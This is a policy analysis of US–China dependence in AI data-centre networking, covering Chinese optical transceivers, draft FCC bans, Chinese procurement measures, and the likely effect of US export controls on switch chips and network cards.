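US data centres rely on Chinese optical transceivers as heavily as Chinese AI clusters rely on US switch chips. Transceivers give China its strongest leverage, because US operators probably couldn't replace the Chinese supply within two years. But Chinese manufacturers would lose many of their best customers if Beijing used that leverage. Beijing can also keep foreign equipment out of data centres it pays for, and China's competition regulator has imposed conditions on Nvidia's networking business that are still in force.

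### Chinese transceivers in US data centres

Chinese companies had about 60% of the world's data-centre transceiver revenue in 2025 and almost two-thirds of the units, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Seven of the ten largest suppliers are Chinese, according to the research firm LightCounting, cited in Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026). TrendForce, another research firm, estimates that Chinese companies have 56% of the world's manufacturing capacity in 2026, according to the trade site I-Connect007.

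The Chinese firm Zhongji Innolight is by far the largest supplier of optical components for data centres. Cignal AI (2026), which tracks the optics market, puts its sales at $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That was 34% of the $7.7 billion market, up from 25% a year earlier. Eoptolink, also Chinese, came second with $1.1 billion.

Cignal AI estimates that more than 60% of Innolight's business is with the largest US cloud companies. If the same share applies to its data-centre optics, these companies bought about $1.6 billion of them in one quarter. Applied Optoelectronics, a US competitor, sold $81 million of data-centre optics to all its customers in the same quarter.

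A shortage of transceivers could quickly affect an AI cluster. An all-optical three-layer fat-tree network uses six transceivers per endpoint, so a cluster of 100,000 AI chips with one network card each would need 600,000. If the operator received only 90% of them, it would be 60,000 short, which is the number needed for 10,000 chips. It could accept less bandwidth between parts of the cluster, as Meta does, or leave some expensive chips idle until more transceivers arrived.

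Counterpoint Research expects that Western suppliers such as Coherent and Lumentum could not take over Chinese suppliers' volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that Nvidia already uses heavily, would need years to do so. Both see manufacturing, rather than design, as the main obstacle. Assembling a fast module requires aligning its optical parts to within nanometres, and customers have to test and approve a new supplier's modules before installing them.

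The Chinese companies depend on this trade too. Counterpoint Research estimates that the leading ones get more than 90% of their revenue for the fastest modules (800 and 1,600 Gb/s) from outside China, mostly from US cloud companies. It attributes this partly to US export controls, which stop Chinese operators from buying Nvidia's best AI chips and so lead them to build clusters that need slower modules. Demand in China may grow, since Huawei's SuperPoDs use far more optics than Nvidia's racks, but Huawei can't replace the US cloud companies' orders soon.

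### American parts inside Chinese modules

Chinese module makers buy two essential parts largely from abroad, lasers and digital signal processors (DSPs). A DSP encodes outgoing data and reconstructs incoming data after the link has distorted it. According to Counterpoint Research, Innolight and Eoptolink get their fast DSPs from Broadcom and Marvell. They buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan.

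The US government could therefore disrupt Innolight's production by blocking sales of DSPs. But if Cignal AI's estimate is right, more than half of the lost output would have gone to American cloud companies.

China has a similar hold over the lasers. Manufacturers make many of the fastest ones from indium phosphide, a crystal they buy as thin wafers. China began requiring licences for indium phosphide exports in February 2025, so officials could slow shipments by approving fewer licences. TrendForce warns that China could tighten exports of the wafers in response to US restrictions. Cignal AI says Chinese controls on rare earths could also cut off the supply of optical isolators, small parts that stop reflected light from disturbing the laser.

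That would eventually hurt Innolight too, because foreign laser makers need the wafers to produce the lasers it buys. Beijing could limit the damage by licensing wafer exports only for lasers that go into Chinese companies' modules, though it would have to rely on foreign manufacturers to comply.

### The draft ban of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as narrowing a broader draft ban on Chinese data-centre devices to one component. The stated aim was to stop Chinese companies from stealing data or planting malware. Innolight's shares fell as much as 16% the day after the report.

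China's embassy told Reuters that the country would "take all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed its interests, according to Cignal AI. The quoted statement doesn't mention transceivers, rare earths or any specific response.

Cignal AI dismisses the security argument, arguing that a transceiver has no outside management connection and cannot store or analyse the data passing through it. Many operators also encrypt the data on the link. This is a good argument against the risk of large-scale spying, but it doesn't address sabotage. Advanced modules contain rewritable firmware, and encryption wouldn't help if a module stopped working on command. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, told the FCC that a compromise in such firmware is harder to detect than one in ordinary software.

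The draft also does not define what counts as a Chinese module. Innolight has factories in Thailand and sells outside China under the name TeraHop. A ban based on the company would cover modules from those factories, but one based on the country of manufacture would not. Cignal AI thinks Reuters' description suggests a company-based ban, but doubts that any ban will last.

| US measure | Status | Effect on Chinese transceivers |
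|---|---|---|
| FCC ban on new models | Reported draft, still open to change in late September | Would stop imports of new models |
| FCC rule on components from listed companies | In force since 13 October 2026 | No direct ban on Innolight's or Eoptolink's modules |
| Defence department's list of Chinese military companies | Includes Innolight since June 2026 | No automatic ban on all purchases |
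| Senate bill S.5548 | In committee in late September | Would bar Innolight and Eoptolink modules from national security systems |

The details of the Senate bill and the military list come from the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026). The bill would give federal agencies five years to adjust and allow renewable exceptions where no suitable substitute exists. Even senators who want Chinese transceivers out of sensitive government systems evidently don't expect to replace them quickly.

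### Did Chinese transceivers escape the ban?

The FCC's newly published final rule doesn't name Innolight or Eoptolink, but that is weak evidence of whether the FCC will adopt the draft ban. The FCC adopted the rule on 22 July, almost two weeks before Reuters reported on the draft. News outlets nonetheless reported in September that the danger had passed, for example in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026). *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, also treated the omission of the two companies as a relief.

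The July rule, set out in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), extends an existing system, the Covered List, which names equipment that US authorities consider an unacceptable security risk. The list includes all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The FCC refuses to authorise new models of listed equipment, so nobody can import or sell them. Until the July rule took effect, another company could put a Huawei chip in its own device. The rule now bars such a device if the FCC would have refused the same device from Huawei. It covers chips, modules and other hardware that process data digitally, but not software, according to a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter, *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*.

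*FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026), a brief on another Chinese financial site, 中财网, notes that the rule could in theory cover DSPs inside transceivers. That would matter only if a company on the FCC's list made them, and Innolight's fast DSPs come from Broadcom and Marvell. The rule still gives Chinese module makers a reason not to switch to Huawei's chips for products they want to sell in the United States.

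If the FCC added Innolight to the Covered List, the July rule could also block US companies' new switches with built-in Innolight optics. The FCC decided against a wider ban on components from any company controlled by a foreign adversary, citing a lack of support in the comments it had received, but reserved the right to reconsider. It is also considering rules on relabelled products, which could cover an Innolight module sold under Cisco's name, for example. The FCC (2026) set September deadlines for comments on these further proposals.

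US restrictions on foreign-made routers suggest how a transceiver ban might work. In March 2026, the FCC added all foreign-made routers to the Covered List unless the defence or homeland security department approved them. Models from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon received approval within about a month. By June, shortages had also led the FCC to let some manufacturers change the hardware in routers it had already authorised. A transceiver ban would probably need similar exceptions on a larger scale.

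Dependence on Chinese optical modules may already be restraining the US government. *Small Agency, Big Reach* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter drawing on a Chinese commentary, argues that Washington wants to avoid measures that endanger supplies such as rare earths and optical modules. This is an outside interpretation, but it fits what the administration has done. Cignal AI notes that the administration exempted optical modules from tariffs in 2025 and that the Commerce Department shelved restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment after that year's trade truce. The truce may explain the shelved restrictions better than fear of a module shortage does.

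China's position could weaken if operators adopt co-packaged optics. This technology puts the parts that produce and receive light in the same package as the switch chip, so operators need fewer separate modules. 华尔街见闻 reports that foreign foundries such as TSMC and GlobalFoundries lead Chinese companies in making the chips for co-packaged optics. Chinese suppliers are stronger in near-packaged optics, which sit close to the chip but outside its package. The same article says, without naming a source, that Innolight and Eoptolink won all of a 12-million-module order from Google in April 2026.

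### Can Beijing use its power as a buyer?

China also has leverage as a customer. Most of what outsiders know about its restrictions on foreign equipment comes from press reports, which focus on AI chips.

| Chinese measure | Status | Does it cover switches and network cards? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres | Reported, based on unnamed sources | The reports describe AI chips |
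| At least 80% domestic "core technologies" in the national data-centre plan | Reported | Not specified |
| Guidance to use fewer Broadcom switches | Reported as a possibility | Switches only |
| 20% price advantage for domestic goods in government procurement | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, when public bodies buy them |

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The Financial Times later described a ban on "Nvidia products", which, taken literally, would include Nvidia's InfiniBand switches and network cards but not Broadcom's switch chips. State officials' survey of Broadcom switch use also suggests that no rule excluded those switches at the time.

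Domestic companies are to supply at least 80% of core technologies "such as chips" under the national plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres, according to *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026), which cites Bloomberg News. How officials calculate the 80% could decide whether operators have to replace foreign networks. If the target applied to a cluster's total price, and the network made up 17% of that price, as in DeepSeek's estimate for Nvidia's standard design, an operator could buy an entirely foreign network and still meet the target by buying everything else from Chinese companies. If the target applied separately to each type of equipment, at least 80% of the network would have to be Chinese.

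The price advantage is the only measure in the table with a published legal text. When Chinese and foreign goods compete for a government contract, the buyer reduces the Chinese bid by 20% before comparing prices. A Chinese switch offered at 120,000 yuan is treated as costing 96,000 and beats a foreign one at 100,000. But a switch with a Broadcom chip can also qualify as Chinese if a vendor such as H3C makes it in China, at least until the government sets stricter requirements for components. The rule covers government bodies and public institutions, such as state universities, but not state-owned companies like China Mobile. China Mobile's March 2026 tender for RoCE switches apparently allowed some foreign technology.

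Private companies have more freedom. Gao reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese executives, who planned to spend 46% of their AI accelerator budget on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30%. The survey didn't cover switches or network cards. Beijing can pressure these companies informally, as it did in urging them not to use Nvidia's H20, but refusing Broadcom's chips would make their clusters more expensive.

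China's buying power would also give Beijing little leverage after a US ban on switch chip sales to China, because Broadcom would already have lost the customers that Beijing could threaten to take away. The threat is more useful before a ban, when it gives US companies a reason to lobby against one.

### The Mellanox conditions

China's market regulator approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of them secret. The public ones require Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and to keep its products compatible with rivals' hardware, according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026). From April 2026, Nvidia could ask the regulator to lift the conditions, but they remain binding until the regulator does so. On 2 December, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee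 on China, said Nvidia had also agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States. He cited a closed-door interview with Nvidia's general counsel but didn't identify the technology or say whether the commitment still applied. Nvidia declined to comment.

A US ban on InfiniBand sales to China could put Nvidia in breach of its duty to supply Chinese customers. As a US company, Nvidia would almost certainly obey the ban, so that duty is unlikely to keep the equipment available in China. But a breach would give China's regulator grounds to punish Nvidia.

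Something similar may already have happened. In September 2025, the regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had violated the Mellanox conditions and Chinese competition law. Nvidia has said in filings that the findings concern its compliance with US export controls, and the regulator has not published a final decision. The conditions apply only to Nvidia, so they would not give China a similar claim against Broadcom if the United States banned sales of Broadcom's switch chips.

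## Would tighter US controls on networking equipment work?

Tighter controls would make large Chinese clusters more expensive but probably wouldn't prevent them, because an operator can use several slower Chinese switch chips instead of one fast American one. Network cards are harder to replace, at least in clusters that use Nvidia's AI chips. Limits on who can manufacture advanced chips would constrain these clusters more than controls on either switch chips or network cards.

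Few US policy proposals concern networking equipment. In a 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, backs six bills on subjects such as AI chips, chipmaking machines and cloud access, but none is mainly about switches or network cards. The table compares five controls that the US government could adopt.

| Control | What it would catch | Likely substitutes | How a breach could come to light |
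|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity threshold for switch chips, just above 25.6 Tb/s | Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, 6 and Ultra, and switches that contain them | Several Centec chips for each Broadcom one; Huawei's switches | Sales records, Chinese tenders |
| Port-speed threshold for network cards, at 400 Gb/s | Nvidia's ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8, AMD's Pollara | Two 200 Gb/s cards per AI chip; Sugon's 400 Gb/s cards | Tenders, seized servers |
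| Link-speed test for AI chips | Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and possibly switch chips | Versions with slower links; Huawei's Ascend chips | Laboratory tests before export |
| Stricter supercomputer control | Any US switch or card for a large cluster | Chinese switches and cards | Large orders for one site |
| Limits on foundries and chipmaking machines | Chinese switch chips made abroad, and later those made in China | SMIC's existing production lines | Foundry records, teardowns of chips |

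### A capacity threshold for switch chips

BIS could require a licence to supply China with any switch chip above a certain capacity. A limit just above 25.6 Tb/s makes the most sense, since Centec's chips of that capacity are already in volume use and a lower limit would mostly send customers to Centec. The rule would also have to cover foreign-made chips, because TSMC makes Broadcom's in Taiwan.

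Chip makers could respond to a capacity threshold for switches as Nvidia did to the 2022 rule on AI chips, by selling a version just below the limit. Operators could also buy more of the slower switch chips. CSIS criticises the 2022 rule for underestimating what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and a threshold for switches would have the same weakness.

### One cluster, three switch chips

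Take a cluster of 16,384 AI chips with 400 Gb/s each, the full size of DeepSeek's design. By the fat-tree formulas, a complete three-layer network of *k*-port switches needs 5/*k* switches per endpoint. If the operator builds only as much of the tree as it needs, the number of switches is:

- with 51.2 Tb/s chips (*k* = 128): 5 × 16,384/128 = 640
- with 25.6 Tb/s chips (*k* = 64): 5 × 16,384/64 = 1,280

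With 12.8 Tb/s chips, each switch has only 32 ports, and the largest three-layer fat-tree connects 32³/4 = 8,192 endpoints, half the cluster. The operator could add a fourth layer, and the network would then need 7/32 switches per endpoint, or 3,584 in total.

A cheaper solution is to build several parallel networks. With eight, as in DeepSeek's design, each network has only 2,048 endpoints. Three layers of 12.8 Tb/s switches can easily connect that many:

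8 × 5 × 2,048/32 = 2,560 switches

The two faster chips need only two layers for each of these networks, at 3/*k* switches per endpoint.

| Switch chip | Largest three-layer fat-tree | One network for all 16,384 chips | Eight parallel networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tb/s | 524,288 endpoints | 3 layers, 640 switches | 2 layers, 384 switches |
| 25.6 Tb/s | 65,536 endpoints | 3 layers, 1,280 switches | 2 layers, 768 switches |
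| 12.8 Tb/s | 8,192 endpoints | 4 layers, 3,584 switches | 3 layers, 2,560 switches |

If the US government blocked 51.2 Tb/s chips, an operator connecting 16,384 AI chips would need 768 switches instead of 384. By DeepSeek's estimate of $4,400 per endpoint, the network would cost about $72 million. That many Huawei AI chips would cost about $800 million at the price China Mobile paid in Hohhot.

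If the operator couldn't get 25.6 Tb/s chips from anyone, it could build the network with 32-port switches instead of 64-port ones. A three-layer fat-tree uses five switch ports per endpoint regardless of switch size, and DeepSeek estimates that one costs $7,500 per endpoint. If a 32-port switch costs half as much as a 64-port one, the network would cost $123 million. If the two cost the same, it would cost less than $246 million, because the price of the optics doesn't change. The extra cost would therefore be between 6% and 22% of the price of the AI chips.

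Performance would also drop slightly. The longest route would pass through five switches instead of three, which would add one or two microseconds by DeepSeek's measurements. That is small compared with the 121 microseconds V3 takes to send one layer's expert traffic.

A capacity threshold raises the price of the cluster but doesn't stop anyone from building it. To stop that, the US would also have to cut off 12.8 Tb/s chips, but Centec already produces those in volume.

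### A port-speed threshold for network cards

A licence requirement for network cards of 400 Gb/s or more could slow a cluster more directly. If each AI chip had a 200 Gb/s card instead of a 400 Gb/s one, transfers would take twice as long, so by DeepSeek's calculation V3 would generate about 34 tokens per second instead of 67.

An operator could avoid most of this slowdown by giving each AI chip two 200 Gb/s cards. The cluster of 16,384 chips would then need 32,768 cards and servers that can each hold 16 cards, but about the same total switch capacity. A rule that limited each card's speed without limiting the total network speed per AI chip would mainly increase sales of slower cards.

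Sugon's 400 Gb/s cards are the main Chinese alternative, but buyers also have to use Sugon's switches and adapt their training software. The threshold would have little effect on Huawei's customers, because Ascend chips have built-in connections to the scale-out network. It would mainly affect companies that buy Nvidia's AI chips, the most powerful of which already require a licence.

The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. BIS could make each H200 licence conditional on the speed and number of network cards in the server. This condition would be easy to check before shipment but much harder afterwards, when the buyer could add cards from another supplier.

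### A link-speed test for AI chips

Several members of Congress want to bring back a link-speed test, alongside other limits. In August 2025, John Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Under it, US companies could sell China only chips that were at most slightly better than those Chinese companies made in commercial volume. BIS would compare the chips on total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar also wanted to limit China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's.

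His *SCALE Act* (2026), introduced in April, turns a similar idea into a bill. It sets the limit at 110% of the performance of the best Chinese chip that can meet at least a quarter of demand from China and the other countries covered. Interconnect bandwidth is one of the performance measures it requires. The bill lowers the limit on total computing power to 5% of America's.

This would be a generous limit on link speed, because fast links are Huawei's strength. The Ascend 910C has 784 GB/s of UnifiedBus bandwidth, counting both directions, so the limit would be about 862 GB/s. Nvidia's H20 would narrowly exceed that at 900 GB/s. But the Ascend 950 has about 2,000 GB/s. If Huawei made enough of them, the limit would rise to 2,200 GB/s, and even a GB200, with 1,800 GB/s, would fall below it. The GB200 would still fail on processing performance, so the restriction would depend almost entirely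 on that measure.

The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary add other products to its definition of AI hardware. If the secretary added switch chips and applied the same formula to them separately, a 25.6 Tb/s chip made in China would set the limit at about 28 Tb/s. Only chips made in China count, so a Centec chip made by a foreign foundry would not raise the limit. If no Chinese-made chip met the volume requirement, the limit would be zero.

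The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), another bill in Congress, sets a fixed threshold: it covers any data-centre chip with interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, even if the chip does little computing. A June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives used the same figure. This threshold adds few AI chips to those the bill already covers, because a chip with such fast links usually exceeds its memory or processing limits too. The H20, for example, stays just below 1,100 GB/s even counting its PCIe connection, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, above the bill's limit of 1,400 GB/s.

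The same wording could have a much larger effect on switch chips. The test applies to any data-centre chip with "1 or more digital processing units", a term that the bill doesn't define. The 1,100 GB/s threshold equals 8.8 Tb/s, so a 12.8 Tb/s switch chip exceeds it even if only traffic in one direction is counted. If a switch chip's packet-processing circuits count as digital processing units, the bill would cover most of Broadcom's recent Tomahawk chips and the finished switches that contain them. The drafters probably didn't intend this. BIS didn't intend its own AI chip controls to cover switches either, but those controls also have a processing threshold, which the 1,100 GB/s test lacks.

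Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export control bills to the final version on 3 December. The act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If Congress keeps the 1,100 GB/s test and BIS applies it to switch chips, Broadcom could lose the right to sell them to China for the same period.

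*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD have lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions. Both companies sell AI chips and network cards, so they have a direct commercial interest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposes further restrictions, according to *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Associated Press, 2026).

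There is also an older argument for leaving link speed out of chip rules. Bill Drexel, then an analyst at the think tank CNAS, said that limiting computing power alone was simpler than looking for a "sweet spot between computing power and interconnect bandwidth". The drawback was that such a limit could also affect graphics chips for video games.

### Stricter use of the supercomputer control

The supercomputer control already depends on cluster size, but it doesn't cover most Ethernet switches. BIS could add code 5A991 to the control's product list, specify which 32-bit format counts towards the limit and require sellers to ask how many AI chips a site will have. The control would then apply to slow switches as well as fast ones. An operator could no longer avoid it by replacing each 51.2 Tb/s Broadcom switch with several older Broadcom models, but could still buy from Centec or Huawei.

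A rule about use would also allow sales to ordinary web and storage companies. Large clusters are relatively conspicuous, which would make such a rule easier to enforce. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) argues that enforcement is fairly tractable for leading general-purpose models, which need thousands to tens of thousands of restricted chips to train, but much harder for specialised models that need only tens or hundreds. Large networking orders are conspicuous too, since a buyer would find it difficult to explain 768 switches for one data centre as office equipment.

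But the buyer can make the order less conspicuous by dividing it among ten distributors. Each would then see about 77 switches and may have no "knowledge" of the cluster. Broadcom, which sells chips to switch vendors, is even further from the end user. To make the control work, BIS would probably need vendors to report their sales to the chip maker, but Chinese vendors could refuse.

### Limits on who can make advanced switch chips

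Washington could make it harder for Chinese designers to have their own switch chips manufactured, rather than restricting US switches. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS to remove the exceptions in its foundry rule for chips that have no stacked memory and fall below a transistor limit. The committee is concerned about AI chips designed to fall just below that limit, but the change would also affect switch chips. A foreign foundry making a 12.8 or 25.6 Tb/s chip for Centec on a 16-nanometre or newer process could no longer clear it on the basis of its low transistor count. Centec would need BIS to approve it as a designer or license the foundry, or it would have to use a Chinese foundry such as SMIC.

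Chip designers can also deceive foundries. Sophgo passed off nearly three million of Huawei's AI dies as its own product, according to the committee. A designer could misdescribe a switch chip in the same way, but the chip's hundreds of high-speed circuits would be hard to hide from an engineer who examined the layout.

Controls on chipmaking machines would also reach Chinese foundries. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would extend restrictions on certain machines from selected factories to all of China. It would give allies such as Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to show progress on similar rules before the Commerce Department acts alone, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. McGuire (2025), the former State Department official, told Congress that the other chip controls depend on the controls on chipmaking machines. ITIF (2025), a think tank that receives funding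 from technology companies, opposes broad bans on chip sales but supports controls on the most advanced machines.

Tighter controls on these machines could also prolong China's lag in fast switch chips. Broadcom used a 5-nanometre process for its first 51.2 Tb/s chip, and the committee reports that China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. A Chinese company could try to make a chip this fast with SMIC's 7-nanometre process, but it would be larger and use more power. The controls wouldn't stop production of 12.8 Tb/s chips, which need only a 14-nanometre process.

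### How could officials detect a breach?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls on AI chips assume officials can check who uses a product and what for after the sale, but don't provide a way to do so. Most of the research on closing this gap is about AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates methods that could be ready in about a year. Only some of these methods would work for switches.

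| Method | Their rating for AI chips | Would it work for switches and cards? |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Yes, but resellers make the trail hard to follow |
| On-site inspection | High | Yes, if China allows it |
| Live or recorded video | Medium | Partly; cables and labels are easy to rearrange |
| Request to return a randomly chosen unit | High | Cards, yes; removing a switch disconnects servers |
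| Location from response delay | High | Only if the equipment can prove its identity and reach an outside server |
| Audit of the seller's customer checks | Medium | Yes, for finished switches more than for switch chips |

The delay method relies on the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal travels from a server to a device and back within two milliseconds, the device must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. Some AI chips can already prove their identity with a cryptographic key, which stops a different chip from answering in their place. Switches would need the same ability. Operators also usually keep switch controls off the public internet for security.

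Knowing a switch's location is also less useful than knowing a chip's. An H100 anywhere in Shanghai is suspicious, but an Ethernet switch may be there legally. Someone could breach the supercomputer control by moving cables so that switches sold for storage connect AI chips instead. To notice this, an inspector would need to see both ends of the cables or records of the traffic.

Inspections in China are slow. According to a House letter quoted by the Select Committee, visits to check chipmaking machines need permission from Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort. The delay gives an operator time to rearrange a network.

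Even in other countries, inspectors can be fooled. US prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to deceive inspectors. Fake switches would be easier to make, since an empty metal case with lights and ports looks much like a real switch. An inspector could expose a fake by sending data through it.

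BIS has few people for this work. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close its resource gap. They suggest relying more on exporters and independent auditors. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, would have the Commerce Department study ways to verify AI chips after export.

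Even the most strictly controlled equipment reaches China. In November 2026, The Business Times reported in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* that a Chinese data centre had a GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's most powerful racks. An NVL72 weighs more than a tonne and contains its own scale-up network. A buyer who can get one into China is unlikely to have trouble bringing in a box of network cards.

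### The case for controls

Supporters of networking controls can point to the small number of companies that supply high-end switches. Reuters names Broadcom, Nvidia and Huawei as sellers in China, and the first two are American. BIS could therefore reach much of the market by writing to two companies. Optical transceivers and servers would be harder to control because many more companies make them.

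A weak network also hurts large training runs most, and those are the AI development Washington most wants to slow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that fast interconnection is essential for training the most advanced models with current methods. For example, halving the speed of DeepSeek's network cards could have slowed V3's training as much as removing half of the cluster's AI chips.

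The difference between US and Chinese switches may also grow. A US operator with 102.4 Tb/s switch chips could connect the 16,384 AI chips in one two-layer network of 192 switches, while a Chinese operator with 25.6 Tb/s switch chips needs 768 switches across eight networks.

Researchers who study international AI agreements have proposed much stronger limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, five of which include restrictions on bandwidth or delay. In one version, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), AI chips have fast links within a small group but links of only about 1 megabit per second to the outside. This is meant to make large training runs about 100 times slower. Inspectors could use cameras to check the special switches this design uses, without learning what the chips are computing.

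Such a limit would slow communication far more than any export control could. The 810 gigabytes of gradients for one update of Llama 3.1 405B take 16 seconds over one 400 Gb/s link, but would take 75 days over a 1 Mb/s link. An export control can at most deny China the newest equipment, which slows a link by a factor of two or four. But enforcing the limit would require access to Chinese data centres, and therefore China's consent.

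Better training methods could cancel out a slowdown of that size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Google DeepMind research on training with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips, and concludes that this undermines the case for bandwidth limits. This objection is strong against a cap that halves a card's speed, but much weaker against the strictest limits, because the gradients would still take 18 hours at 1 Mb/s. These methods also mainly reduce gradient traffic, while V3's heaviest traffic was between experts.

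Some buyers of AI chips could have avoided stricter conditions under the draft US rule of March 2026 if they ran software that prevented the chips from forming large clusters, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which cites Reuters. The US has since withdrawn the draft. A software limit doesn't depend on who made the switches, so Chinese substitutes wouldn't defeat it, but a buyer with full control of its servers might remove it.

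### Objections and replies

The most practical objection to a switch threshold is that Ethernet switches are general-purpose. A 51.2 Tb/s switch can carry video, bank transactions and cloud storage as well as gradients, so a ban would affect companies that train no models. BIS could avoid this by restricting use instead of capacity, but a rule about use is harder to enforce. It could also set the threshold so high that few ordinary data centres would need a faster switch. That would work only if BIS kept raising the threshold, and the 33-megabit limit still in 5A991 suggests it might not.

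China also has a large stock of foreign switches, which a ban on new sales would leave in place. Tencent alone has probably connected about 5,100 of them. A ban could still work over five years, because old switches need spare parts and software fixes and new clusters need more switches, but these needs wouldn't limit China much in the first year or two. Buyers would also stock up if they saw a ban coming. When the United States and its allies restricted some chipmaking machines but not others, China's share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of older lithography machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. BIS would have to act without warning to prevent similar stockpiling of switches.

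Huawei's products are a more serious problem for supporters of tighter controls, because customers can buy AI chips, scale-up links and Ethernet switches from one Chinese company. Moolenaar's 2025 letter cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips because of persistent technical problems. That suggests Huawei's equipment was a poor substitute for some developers in 2025, but Moolenaar doesn't say whether the network was at fault, and Huawei has since released a new generation. Supporters have a better reply in that making extra switch chips could take some of SMIC's capacity from AI chips, though at most about one wafer in eleven.

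US companies would lose sales. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy, argues in an article for the Asia Society that export controls have done major collateral damage to US makers of chipmaking machines. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, replied in 2024 that such companies were thriving after two years of controls. Neither source is disinterested, and the machine makers' experience doesn't fit either argument well. Their sales held up partly because China spent heavily on machines that the rules still allowed. Its total spending on foreign equipment and services was $38 billion in 2024. Broadcom could not make up lost sales this way if a rule covered all its fast switch chips. But US cloud companies are buying so much AI equipment that Broadcom might be able to sell much of the same production in the US.

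Lost sales would also become income for Chinese competitors. ITIF argues that US chip controls hasten China's rise instead of slowing it. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology offer the best evidence against this view. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), they conclude that allowing H200 sales does not appear to have changed China's effort to build its own AI technology. Beijing's campaign for Chinese chips in the public sector supports the same conclusion.

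The argument for tighter controls is stronger for state-owned buyers than for private ones. ByteDance and Tencent have had good reasons to keep buying the fastest foreign chips, and a US ban would make them buy from Centec instead. Their engineers would then help Centec find and fix faults. Moolenaar wants to sell China enough US hardware to keep it dependent, and the same reasoning would favour continued sales of 25.6 Tb/s switch chips. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of optical transceivers, which would hurt the US companies building the largest clusters.

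Finally, Chinese developers can train models abroad. The Select Committee cites a report that ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. A control on switch exports to China would not affect the network connecting those chips. To do so, it would have to cover Chinese-run clusters in other countries, as BIS's November 2026 rule now does for AI chips.

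### Do inference and reinforcement learning still need one large cluster?

Networking controls would matter less if Chinese companies spent more of their computing power on work that doesn't need thousands of closely connected chips. The clearest example is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. DeepSeek spreads one copy of V3 over at least 320 chips, and separate copies exchange little data. An operator could divide 16,384 chips into 51 such groups, each with a two-layer network of 30 switches built on 12.8 Tb/s switch chips. All the groups together would need 1,530 switches, compared with 2,560 for a single network connecting the whole cluster.

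Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. An anonymous reader argues in a comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk that this makes chips designed for inference, such as the H20, more useful for developing advanced models. The comment is weak evidence, but a rough calculation supports its claim.

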